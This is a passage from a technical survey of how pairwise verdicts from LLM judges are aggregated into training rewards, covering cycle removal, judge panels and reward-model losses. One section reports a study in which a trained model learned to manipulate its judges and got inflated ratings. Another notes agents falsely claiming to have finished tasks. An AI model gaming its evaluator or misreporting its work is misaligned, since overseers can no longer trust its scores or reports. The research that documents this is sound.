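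If ties count as half a win, TCR can also improve on win rate only for prompts where the verdicts contain a cycle, because the two methods otherwise give identical advantages. Cycles are probably more common in training than on RewardBench 2, because one model writes all the answers, but most of the training signal may still be the same.

The evidence for a small advantage is that TCR repeatedly scored higher. In a separate experiment with four judge prompts, it beat Elo by 0.4 to 2.3 points and win rate by 0.8 to 1.7. With the main experiment's prompt, it scored 51.8 this time, so its score changed between the two experiments by more than its lead over Elo in the main one.

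### Whether a cycle shows which verdict is wrong

The argument for TCR is that wrong verdicts are in more cycles than correct ones. Suppose each verdict is right with probability $p$, and the judge wrongly prefers an answer to one that ranks $d$ places above it. Each of the $d-1$ answers between them forms a cycle with the pair if the judge compares it correctly with both, so the expected number of these cycles is $(d-1)p^2$. A correct verdict forms a cycle only if at least one other verdict is wrong, so among $n$ answers it is in fewer than about $(n-2)p(1-p)$ cycles on average.

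Liu, Zhang and colleagues checked this with simulated judges and groups of eight to twelve answers. On average, 85% of the verdicts that the greedy procedure deleted were wrong, compared with 20% of all verdicts.

The argument fails for three answers. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each answer has one win and one loss, and all three verdicts belong to the same cycle. The procedure has no basis for deciding which verdict is wrong, so it has to delete one arbitrarily. With $p = 0.7$, a verdict deleted at random from such a cycle is wrong only 43% of the time. With $p = 0.9$, this falls to 37%, because most cycles then contain only one wrong verdict. A random deletion also gives each answer the same chance of coming first, so it replaces a three-way tie with noise. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is weak with three answers.

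In larger groups, the rewards can still depend on an arbitrary choice between tied answers. In the earlier five-answer example, the verdicts follow the order A, B, C, D, E, except that E beats A. A and B both have three wins and one loss, so they tie for first place in the greedy procedure. If the procedure picks A first, it deletes only the mistaken verdict. If it picks B and then A, it also deletes A's correct win over B, and B gets the highest reward.

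The simulations also make mistakes equally likely on every pair, whereas real judges mostly confuse answers of similar quality. Such mistakes often leave no cycle. Position bias can also cause cycles, so not all cycles are random. Collecting several votes per pair gives more information, because the method can then discount the narrowest majority.

### Repeated votes and fixed opponents

*RRC* (Ranking-based Reward Construction) uses vote counts in this way. Wang and colleagues start with eight answers and have a generative reward model vote up to eight times on each pair, with the answers in random order. They then remove cycles using what they call a Kemeny-style adjustment, although it is essentially the ranked pairs method. An answer's reward is 0.1 times the number of answers ranked below it.

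In the other version, a fixed reference model writes eight anchors in advance, and each answer gets a reward of 0.1 for every anchor it beats. Wang and colleagues argue that if the model being trained wrote the anchors, they would improve as it did, and the same answer would get a lower reward over time.

They compared both versions with a scalar reward model and with a generative reward model used in the usual way, where the reward is the probability that the model prefers an answer to a single reference answer. When the model reasons before its verdict, these probabilities carry little information about close comparisons. In a related reward model that judged single answers, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

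The table shows results for a Llama-3.1-8B model that wrote out its reasoning, with reward models of the same size. The number of calls follows from the design.

| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | Arena-Hard v2 | Calls per prompt | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 33.2% | 7.4% | 8 | 8.2 h |
| Verdict probability | 35.8% | 7.8% | 8 | 10.5 h |
| Round robin, one vote | 38.7% | 9.0% | 28 | 13.2 h |
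| Round robin, eight votes, no cycles | 40.0% | 10.4% | 224 | 15.2 h |
| Eight anchors, one vote | 39.4% | 11.0% | 64 | 10.6 h |
| Eight anchors, eight votes | 41.3% | 11.2% | 512 | 11.8 h |

The anchor version, which does not remove cycles, gives the largest improvement on AlpacaEval2, from 35.8% to 41.3%. Most of this gain comes with one vote per comparison, and using eight votes adds the remaining 1.9 points. In the round-robin version, eight votes and cycle removal together add 1.3 points.

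Extra judge calls explain only part of the gain. With smaller reward models, Wang and colleagues gave the single-reference method as many calls as the ranking methods and took a majority vote. Its AlpacaEval2 score rose from 31.4% to 32.8%, while the round robin reached 36.4% and the anchor method 35.8%. Comparing an answer with several opponents therefore helped more than repeating the comparison with one.

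Wang and colleagues' test of cycle removal is less convincing. Without cycle removal, the round robin's AlpacaEval2 score was 0.6 points lower with the smaller reward model and 1.9 points lower with the larger one. If the larger model used eight votes in this test, its score without cycle removal would be 38.1%, below the 38.7% it reached with a single vote. Extra votes are unlikely to have made the reward worse, so chance probably accounts for some of the difference. AlpacaEval2 has only 805 prompts, so a win rate near 40% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and they do not report how much results vary between training runs.

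They mistakenly say that the number of comparisons in a round robin grows in proportion to $m \log m$ for $m$ answers. Their own formula, $m(m-1)/2$, grows with the square of $m$. Using $n$ anchors takes $mn$ comparisons, which is fewer only when $n$ is below $(m-1)/2$, or at most three anchors for eight answers. Their main experiments used eight anchors for eight answers, which took 64 calls instead of 28. Training was still faster with anchors, perhaps because the judge can start on an answer as soon as the model has written it, without waiting for the rest of the group.

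Wang and colleagues are only partly right that their rewards reflect how much better one answer is than another. If the verdicts fit a single order, the win counts are always 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0, however large the differences in quality. Cycle removal produces the same evenly spaced values even when the verdicts do not fit one. Wins against anchors can show larger gaps, because one answer may beat six anchors while the next best beats only two.

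### Training a judge on its own ranking

In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train one model, Qwen3-8B, as both writer and judge, without outside labels. The model writes four answers to a prompt, then votes four times on each of the six pairs, twice in each order. An answer's reward is its share of the 24 votes. This is Borda's rule, because it adds up individual votes rather than majority wins, though Ou and colleagues call it Copeland-style.

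Each vote also earns a reward for the judge:

$$r_{\text{vote}} = \text{sign}\big(\text{score of the winner} - \text{score of the loser}\big)$$

A vote gets 1 if it agrees with the overall ranking, −1 if it contradicts it, and 0 if the two answers have the same score. In the ten-vote example above, B has more votes than A overall, 20 to 17, so the six votes that preferred A to B would each get −1, even though they were the majority on that pair. Training on these rewards would push the judge toward preferring B to A because of the results of the other comparisons.

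The method trains the judge to do what aggregation would otherwise do after the votes. In fewer than 50 training steps, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 52.4% to 59.9%, close to the 62.2% of the much larger Qwen3-32B. Without the judge's reward, it reached only 54.5%, so training the judge appears to have improved the responses.

That result does not show that the judge became more accurate, because Ou and colleagues did not test it against outside labels. A judge can earn a high reward by making the same mistake every time. If it usually prefers the worse of two answers, and the rest of the ranking does not correct this, training penalises the occasional correct vote. We expect such a judge to become more decisive and gain less from further votes, as with other models trained to agree with their own majority.

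Biases can grow in this loop without the safeguards. When the judge no longer saw each pair in both orders, it began to favour the second answer, and the win rate reached only 54.0%. The full method also ignores comparisons in which one answer is more than about 20% longer than the other, and gives a win more weight when the winner is shorter. On a summarisation task, these length rules kept the average output at around 600 tokens. Without them, the average passed 1,000 within a few steps.

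### Cheaper tournaments

A full round robin requires many comparisons at every training step, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a format in which the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of answers. Plain knockouts ranked the answers less accurately because two good ones could meet early, so the researchers seed the draw. One answer in the group is the model's most likely output, which it produces without random sampling. The judge first compares every other answer with this one, and its scores determine the seeds. The highest seed then meets the lowest in the knockout. The final ranking depends on how far each answer gets, with average scores separating those that went out in the same round.

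For eight answers, a seeded knockout takes seven seeding matches and seven knockout matches. Judging each match in both orders takes 28 calls, the same as a round robin judged in one order. The seeded knockout therefore saves calls only in groups of more than eight, or when the round robin would also be judged in both orders.

*RankBuffer* (2026) reuses earlier judgments instead. For each prompt, it keeps an ordered list of reference answers, starting with four. The judge places each new answer in one of the gaps in the list, using one call per answer. If several answers fall into the same gap, the judge ranks them together in one more call. The method then converts the full ranking into evenly spaced rewards and updates the list. It adds answers that rank above the top reference, below the bottom one or in the middle of a crowded gap, and drops references that are no longer useful.

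Its experiments compare this with earlier methods under the same conditions. Qwen3-8B wrote eight answers per prompt, and Qwen3-30B-A3B judged them over 200 training steps with 20 prompts each. Tournament-GRPO runs three knockout tournaments with random draws. The score is the average of four chat and writing benchmarks.

| Reward | Average score | Calls per prompt | Judge tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
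| Separate scores (GRPO) | 53.1 | 7.8 | 25 million |
| *RankBuffer* | 57.3 | 9.2 | 89 million |
| Tournament-GRPO | 56.8 | 21.0 | 157 million |
| *ArenaRL* | 57.5 | 25.3 | 155 million |
| Round robin, ranked by win rate | 56.4 | 25.8 | 188 million |
| Round robin from *RRC* | 57.7 | 26.0 | 201 million |
| Seven fixed anchors from *RRC* | 51.6 | 54.7 | – |

All the ranking methods except the fixed anchors did better than separate scores, by 3.3 to 4.7 points. It is unclear which of these five methods is best. The two round robins use nearly the same reward and differ mainly in how they handle ties, yet their scores are 1.3 points apart, which is also the full range of the five methods. The number of calls and tokens is therefore a better basis for choosing among them. *RankBuffer* needs about a third as many calls as a round robin and less than half as many tokens, although it still uses 3.5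 times as many tokens as separate scores.

The fixed anchors were the best version in Wang and colleagues' experiments but did worse here than separate scores. They were existing answers from a public dataset rather than samples from a reference model, and the trained model probably came to write better answers than these. If all eight answers beat all seven anchors, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *RankBuffer*'s lists show this kind of improvement, since by the end of training the model itself had written most of their best reference answers.

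Even so, updating the list did not always help. Updating it throughout training raised the average score from 55.0 to 57.3 when the list started with answers from the dataset, but lowered the score from 56.5 to 55.3 when the list started with the model's own answers.

The same model was also the judge in both training and evaluation, so any quirk in its preferences would raise both the training reward and the final score, and the comparison could not reveal it.

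### When the model learns to exploit its judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues designed their study of training with judges to expose that problem. They treated the verdicts of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct and used its labels to train smaller judges. They then trained other models against the small judges and used the large model to check the results.

In most of their experiments, they scored each answer separately, but in one they compared answers in pairs and used each answer's average win rate against the rest of its group as the reward. Training took about six times as long as with separate scores, so they did not repeat the experiment on a larger scale.

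The two pairwise judges in this experiment, both based on Qwen3-8B, were accurate on ordinary test pairs. The judge that gave its verdict immediately agreed with gpt-oss-120b 90.0% of the time, and the one that reasoned first agreed 94.8% of the time. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained against the first judge learned to get high ratings from it but got low ratings from gpt-oss-120b. When the training used the reasoning judge, ratings from both that judge and gpt-oss-120b rose, so the training appeared to succeed.

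The second model had learned to write answers that manipulate judges instead of helping the user. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had not been used in the training. On Arena-Hard v2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the small model scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and 86.8%. In the experiments with separate scores, the model learned a similar trick, and rewriting the large judge's instructions to warn against it did not help.

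Aggregating votes can make this kind of failure worse. Suppose one of eight answers contains a trick that works on the judge in 70% of votes. With one vote per pair, that answer wins an average of 4.9 of its seven comparisons. With a majority of nine votes per pair, it wins an average of 6.3, so training reinforces the trick more strongly. Removing cycles doesn't prevent this, because an answer that beats all the others is not part of any cycle. Similarly, in Wilson and colleagues' experiment with corrupted rewards, random errors hardly changed the direction of training, but errors that followed a rule could reverse it.

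The average win rate within a group is always one half, so the average training reward can't show whether the answers are improving. Liu, Yu and colleagues tracked progress by comparing the model's answers with GPT-4o's, but the reasoning judge and gpt-oss-120b both rated the manipulative answers highly in that test too. They discovered the manipulation by reading the answers themselves.

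## Combining several different judge models

Calling one judge model repeatedly can't correct its systematic errors, because every call shares them. Votes from other models can correct these errors if those models make different mistakes. Models also differ in accuracy, so a panel needs a way to decide how much each vote should count.

### Equal votes from unequal judges

Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote of the three is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker judges can outvote the stronger one. A developer who knows each judge's accuracy $p$ does best by weighting its vote by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The strong judge gets a weight of 2.20 and each weak one gets 0.41, so at least six weak judges would have to agree to outvote the strong one.

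Measuring accuracy requires labelled pairs. Without them, a developer can estimate reliability from the comparisons themselves, using a judge-aware version of the Bradley-Terry model. It multiplies the difference in strength between two answers by a discrimination parameter $\gamma_k$ for judge $k$:

$$P(\text{judge } k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_k(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

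If one answer is one point stronger than another, a judge with $\gamma = 2$ prefers the stronger answer 88% of the time and a judge with $\gamma = 0.5$ prefers it 62% of the time. A judge with $\gamma = 0$ chooses at random.

Fitting the model means finding the strengths and discrimination parameters that make all the votes most likely. Let $N^k_{ij}$ be the number of votes that judge $k$ gives to answer $i$ over answer $j$, and $E^k_{ij}$ the number the model expects. Setting the derivatives of the log-likelihood to zero gives one equation for each answer $i$ and one for each judge $k$:

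$$\sum_k \gamma_k \sum_{j \neq i} \left(N^k_{ij} - E^k_{ij}\right) = 0, \qquad \sum_{i<j} (\theta_i - \theta_j)\left(N^k_{ij} - E^k_{ij}\right) = 0$$

In the ordinary model, each answer's expected wins equal its actual wins. The first equation keeps this condition but weights judge $k$'s votes by $\gamma_k$. If every judge votes equally often on every pair, the final order is the same as in a Borda count with weighted votes. The second equation sets the weights, giving a judge a high $\gamma_k$ if it reliably votes for the answers that the common ranking puts higher, especially when the gap is large.

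Doubling every $\gamma$ and halving every strength leaves the predictions unchanged, so only the ratios between the judges' $\gamma$ values are meaningful. Reversing the whole ranking and flipping the sign of every $\gamma$ also leaves the predictions unchanged. The method rules out this reversal by requiring every $\gamma$ to be positive, which assumes that the panel as a whole tends to prefer the better item.

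### What the weights add

In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) fitted this model to the judges' probabilities instead of their votes. They call it BT-σ, where $\sigma_k$ is $1/\gamma_k$. The eight judges, all open models with at most nine billion parameters, compared every pair of answers in both orders on two datasets with human ratings. SummEval has 100 news articles with 16 summaries each, and Topical-Chat has 60 conversations with six possible replies each. The table shows the average Spearman correlation with the human rankings.

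| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Eight judges, average win probability | 45.2% | 54.6% |
| Eight judges, ordinary Bradley-Terry | 49.4% | 58.5% |
| Eight judges, BT-σ | 50.5% | 59.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B alone, Bradley-Terry on probabilities | 50.4% | 59.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B alone, Bradley-Terry on votes | 50.0% | 63.7% |

Weighting the judges adds 1.1 points on SummEval and 1.4 on Topical-Chat. The larger gap between the first two rows cannot come from the Bradley-Terry model itself, because that model gives the same ranking as adding up win probabilities when every pair has been compared equally often. The likely cause is position bias, since Qian and colleagues describe averaging over the two presentation orders only for the Bradley-Terry methods.

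The panel of eight judges was hardly better than its best member, Gemma-2-9B, on SummEval. On Topical-Chat, Gemma-2-9B's votes alone did better than every panel tested.

The estimated reliabilities, $1/\sigma_k$, track a judge's consistency more closely than its quality. On SummEval and Topical-Chat, their correlations were 0.90 and 0.93 with the share of answer triples that did not form a cycle, and 0.72 and 0.67 with the judge's agreement with people.

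Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, apply the same model to votes and add confidence intervals. In their simulations, the ordinary model gave biased estimates because it treated unequal judges equally. As the number of comparisons grew, its 95% intervals narrowed around those estimates and contained the true score less and less often.

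Another test used six weak judges and two strong ones. Weighting raised the Spearman correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92, but the reference came from fitting the weighted model to the full dataset, which favours weighting. In a more informative comparison, with human votes on 20 models from Chatbot Arena, weighting ten judges raised the correlation from 0.970 to 0.996. Weighting also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but GPT-4 led Claude-v1 by only 0.003 points, and each score had a margin of error of about 0.21.

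The parameters can also help find a broken judge. In the mixed pool, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B had a $\gamma$ of 0.05, compared with 1.42 for a Qwen model a tenth of its size. A 70-billion-parameter model is unlikely to choose at random on every pair, so a developer who sees such a low value should check whether the program is parsing the verdicts correctly.

### When most judges share a bias

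The discrimination parameter measures agreement with a ranking that the judges produce. Suppose five of eight judges prefer longer answers. The common ranking shifts towards longer answers, and the three judges that ignore length look unreliable. One very consistent judge can outweigh several erratic ones, but not a majority that is just as consistent. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that, without labels, their method cannot distinguish a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority.

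In *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example of three judges comparing two coding answers. Answer A is correct but terse, and answer B is polished but has a fatal bug. A coding expert prefers A 62% of the time, while two general judges each prefer it only 15% of the time. Pooling equal numbers of votes from each judge gives A a 31% win rate, and collecting more votes only makes the wrong result more certain. A single reliability number per judge can't describe this disagreement, because the general judges value different things from the expert and are no noisier.

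Their own model adds a term for each judge's systematic departures from the consensus, so it can output the expert's ranking separately, but a developer still has to know which judge is the expert.

*LLMAdBench* gives a real example of a shared bias. When advertisements in chatbot answers had no "sponsored" label, people preferred those placed late in the answer to those placed after it, but seven of the eight judges ranked placement after the answer highest. A majority vote of the eight agreed with people about as often as the best single judge did, differing by less than 0.3 points for both labelled and unlabelled advertisements. A small judge trained on human preferences did better than the panel.

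The eight judges often disagreed, but disagreement alone does not make a panel useful. Position bias probably caused some of this disagreement, since swapping the order of the two answers changed 31% of a judge's verdicts on average.

### Three small judges against a large one

The strongest result in favour of panels comes from Hu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*. Their method, preference graph ensembling and denoising (PGED), has three steps:

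1. It adds up the wins that all the judges give each answer over each other answer, ignoring ties.
2. It removes cycles with a greedy procedure like the one in TCR, but takes the number of wins into account.
3. It ranks each answer by how many others it beats, directly or through a chain of wins.

Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question, and the judges chose one. The table shows the average score on five benchmarks covering programming, mathematics, chat and general assistance.

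| Judge | With cycles | Cycles removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 52.0 | 53.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| The three small judges together | 54.9 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2-72B | 53.1 | 55.0 |

A single answer from Qwen2-72B scored 51.3, so each judge alone improved on that only a little. With cycles removed, the panel scored 3.4 points more than its best member and 2.0 more than the large judge. It beat the large judge on all five benchmarks, although its members together have less than a third as many parameters. The leads on individual benchmarks were small, however, and the largest was 3 points on HumanEval, or about five of its 164 programming problems.

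Hu and colleagues also prove that PGED recovers the true order with high probability if there are enough judges, each verdict is right more than half the time, and errors are independent. Real judges' errors are not independent, and the proof offers little support for a panel of three. For ten answers and verdicts that are right 80% of the time, the formula requires 167 judges to guarantee a 95% chance of recovering the true order.

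### How many independent votes a panel is worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple measured how far nine models from seven families fall short of independence. The calculation uses the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between two judges' errors on the same items. A panel of $k$ judges is then worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6.

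The table gives the results for four tests with 1,000 items each. The first three use the majority of 100 people's labels as the right answer, and RewardBench consists of pairwise comparisons. The last column gives the panel's estimated accuracy if its members' errors were independent.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel | Best judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
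| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge beat the panel on three tests and nearly tied with it on the fourth. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time on MNLI.

Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. Errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the pair with the most correlated errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's worth to 1.93 votes. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike, and the panel's accuracy on MNLI fell to 69.2%.

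Weighting the votes did not reliably improve the panel's accuracy. Kohli first weighted each judge by its accuracy, for a gain of at most 0.2 points. This is a weak test, because judges between 64% and 72% accurate get almost equal weights. A stronger method, Dawid-Skene, estimates each judge's pattern of errors without labels. It lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on MNLI and raised it by 0.8 points on AlphaNLI.

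### Strong judges that fail on the same cases

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Each judge read the agent's record, looked at its last screenshots and gave a verdict of success or failure. The test had 1,019 runs with human labels. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 89.7% of all runs but only 69.7% of a harder subset.

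A majority vote of the top three judges was about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone, but cost several times as much. If the judges' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 97% of the time, a gain of seven points. The gain was smaller partly because every judge made the same mistake most often, which was to accept an unfinished task as complete, often because the agent claimed to have finished it.

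Sun and colleagues also report that on 99% of runs, at least one judge in the pool was right. This doesn't show that a better voting rule could come close to 99%, because with only two possible verdicts, if one judge accepts almost everything and another rejects almost everything, one of them will nearly always be right. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 99.8% of the successful runs and GPT-5.2 rejected 92.2% of the failed ones, so at least one of these two was right on 95% of runs or more.

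Agreement between judges was more useful for building training data, where a developer can discard disputed cases. Sun and colleagues kept only runs on which several strong judges agreed almost unanimously, about 85% of the total. They trained a nine-billion-parameter judge on these labels and then used reinforcement learning, mainly on failed runs that the judge still mistook for successes. They attribute those mistakes to the difficulty of the cases, not to wrong labels. The judge's accuracy rose from 76.7% to 86.1%.

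### When a panel beats its best member

Combining judges seems to work better when they are similarly accurate. In the PGED experiment, the three small judges individually scored within 0.3 points of each other, so no strong judge was outvoted by weaker ones. In Qian and colleagues' experiment on Topical-Chat, the judges' correlations with human rankings ranged from 17% to 59%, and the panel barely improved on the best judge, even with estimated weights.

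For voting to help much, the judges must make different mistakes as well as have similar accuracy. The top three judges in *OSReward* were within 0.2 points of each other but gained only about one point from voting. Hu and colleagues do not report how strongly their judges' errors were correlated, but the gain from combining the judges suggests that many errors were not shared. Small models may be better suited to voting because more of their errors are random. The strongest models' remaining errors tend to fall on the same difficult cases, so PGED's success with small models from 2024 may not carry over to a panel of current leading models.

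How successful a panel looks also depends on what it is compared with. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges had an average accuracy of 67.5%, so the panel's 72.0% was 4.5 points better than choosing a judge at random. A developer with no labels may therefore reasonably use a panel to avoid relying on a poor judge. It is better to label a few hundred cases if possible. Kohli's estimates of the number of effective votes became stable at about 200 items, and the same labels would help identify the most accurate judge and show whether any other judge corrects its mistakes.

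## Voting rules in the training of scalar reward models

A scalar reward model gives each answer one score, and the answer with the higher score wins any comparison. These comparisons can't form a cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A also scores higher than C. Borda, Copeland and Kemeny therefore all rank the answers by score. Calling the model again doesn't change the ranking, since the same answer gets the same score each time.

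The labels used to train a scalar reward model can contradict each other. People or LLM judges can disagree about the same pair, and labels on different pairs can form cycles. Training has to turn all of these labels into one set of scores, so the training loss acts as a voting rule.

### The training loss as a voting rule

Each label names a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ to a question $x$. Standard training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which adds up over all labels:

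$$L = \sum \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\right)$$

A label adds 0.69 to the loss when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Conflicting labels pull the scores in opposite directions. If six of ten labels prefer A to B and there are no other data, the loss is lowest when A's score is $\log(6/4) \approx 0.41$ higher than B's, which corresponds to a predicted 60% chance that A is preferred to B.

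Minimising this loss is the same as fitting the Bradley-Terry model. The scores therefore rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count if the reward model can give every answer any score and every pair has the same number of labels.

As with Borda's rule, near-duplicate answers can change the result. Halpern and colleagues describe a version of the loss that reduces this effect by giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others.

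### When answers share parameters

A real reward model can't set each score freely. It computes all of them from the same parameters, which is how it can score new answers, but it also means that training on one pair changes the scores of others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied a simple case. Each answer $y$ has a fixed list of features $\phi(y)$, such as a language model's internal representation of it, and training learns only a weight for each feature. The reward is then linear in the features:

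$$r_\theta(y) = \theta \cdot \phi(y)$$

They considered two requirements from social choice theory. Pareto optimality requires that if every voter prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a single ranking of the answers agrees with the majority on every pair, and some set of weights can produce that ranking, the rewards follow it.

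If each answer's score can be set independently and every pair has the same number of labels, the Bradley-Terry loss meets the first requirement but can fail the second. With linear rewards, it can fail both, even if every voter ranks all the answers and each voter's ranking matches some linear reward function.

Ge and colleagues proved that both requirements can also fail for many other losses. Their result covers any loss whose penalty for one label is $\ell(r(y^-) - r(y^+))$, where $\ell$ falls below $\ell(0)$ somewhere and is either convex and nondecreasing, or strictly convex. The hinge and exponential losses also meet these conditions.

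Their counterexample has six answers, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) showed in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that four are enough. Suppose the two features are detail and clarity. Two readers care about both, but twice as much about clarity as about detail. A third reader wants less detail and doesn't care about clarity.

| Answer | Detail | Clarity | Value to the first two readers | Value to the third reader | Fitted reward |
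|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.54 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

All three readers prefer D to C, but fitting the Bradley-Terry loss to their 18 labels gives weights of about 0.33 for detail and 0.21 for clarity, so C gets a higher reward than D. This also violates pairwise majority consistency, because two of the three readers rank the responses A, B, D, C, and weights of 1 for detail and 2 for clarity would produce that order.

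If the readers agreed on everything, training could find weights that put every pair in the right order and then keep increasing them. Disagreement limits how large the weights can grow, because large weights make the loss on the outvoted labels very high. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this limit to a budget, most of which the fit uses on pairs that differ a lot, such as A and C. Putting C and D in the right order hardly reduces the loss, because their features are almost the same.

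Later training can magnify a reward difference as small as 0.001. If C and D were the only two answers in a group, GRPO would turn that difference into an advantage of 1 for C and −1 for D.

Pareto optimality can also fail with more flexible rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. Their example for polynomials of degree $d$ needs $d(d+1)+2$ answers, which is 4 for linear rewards and 112 for degree ten. These proofs show that failure is possible, but not how often it happens in a large reward model.

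Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured how often linear rewards contradict real majority preferences. Their data came from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a question. On samples of 500 questions, linear rewards fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss reversed the group's preference on 2.24% of the pairs where all five people agreed and 22.71% of the pairs with a smaller majority.

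Their method, which penalises reversed majorities directly, reversed only 0.44% and 1.72% of them. Some weights therefore respect nearly all the majorities, so the features are not the main obstacle. However, they tested both methods on the statements they had used for fitting, so the results don't show how either would rank new answers. Their method also used majority labels while the Bradley-Terry fit used individual votes, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the loss.

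Choosing the training pairs differently may also help. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that, under further assumptions, linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality again if the differences between the compared answers are equally large and point evenly in all directions, though pairwise majority consistency can still fail.

### Whether ordinary training respects majorities

Suppose 100 people rank three answers from best to worst. Of these, 51 rank them A, B, C, 48 rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, B, A. A beats both B and C by 51–49, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B beats C by 99–1, so B wins 148 comparisons in total and A only 102. Even if each answer's score can be set independently, a reward model trained on all the comparisons scores B 0.69 points above A and predicts that 67% of people prefer B to A, when only 49% do.

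Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that Borda and Copeland rarely disagree in practice because developers usually pay for only one label per pair. They assume that every pair has exactly one label and that training can set each answer's score independently. Every comparison is then unanimous, so the two rules give the same order. Under these assumptions, training gives the highest score to an answer that wins all its comparisons, and it recovers the full order if the labels fit one.

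This result is weaker than it sounds, because each "majority" is one person. If a randomly chosen person labels each pair in the example, A wins both of its comparisons only 26% of the time, while B wins both of its comparisons 49% of the time. Training follows the labels, but they often don't match what most people prefer.

A reward model also learns from many similar pairs across different prompts. If 51% of the labels on such pairs favour one kind of answer, the shared parameters will probably fit that proportion, and the result will be closer to Borda's again.

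Xiao and colleagues also mention that OpenAI has labellers rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. If one person ranks all the answers to a prompt, the labels can't form a cycle, and a model that can give each answer any score learns that person's order.

### Training on majority labels

When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing their votes with one label for the majority's choice:

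$$L_{\text{maj}} = \sum_{i,j:\, N_{ij} > N_{ji}} \log\left(1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}\right)$$

Here $N_{ij}$ is again the number of votes for answer $i$ over answer $j$. Each pair now counts once, so an answer's number of wins is the number of opponents it beats by a majority. With free scores, training therefore gives Copeland's order, for the same reason that training on all the votes gives Borda's order. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems already use majority labels.

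Training on majority labels discards the size of each majority. Suppose 100 people label a pair, and the reward model trains on only that pair. If it trains on all the votes, the best difference between the scores is 0.04 after a 51–49 split and 4.60 after a 99–1 split. With majority labels, both splits produce the same label, and training keeps increasing the difference either way until something else stops it.

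In the example with 100 people, majority labels put A first, because its two 51–49 wins count for more than B's 99–1 win over C. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the developer wants. A is the favourite of 51 people, but the other 49 rank it last. B is everyone's first or second choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, Borda's rule tends to favour compromises like B over answers that divide people.

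Ge and colleagues proved that, with linear rewards, majority labels restore pairwise majority consistency, but no linear rule based only on majorities can guarantee Pareto optimality. Choosing the order with the best Kemeny score among those that linear rewards can produce does not guarantee it either.

They designed a rule that meets both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the answers that some set of weights can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the highest Copeland score. Ranking $m$ answers requires solving up to about $m^2$ small optimisation problems. The rule also assumes that each voter's ranking fits some set of weights.

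### Cycles and maximal lotteries

If the majority preferences form a cycle, no scalar reward can agree with all of them. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, a scalar reward that agrees with every majority exists whenever there is no cycle.

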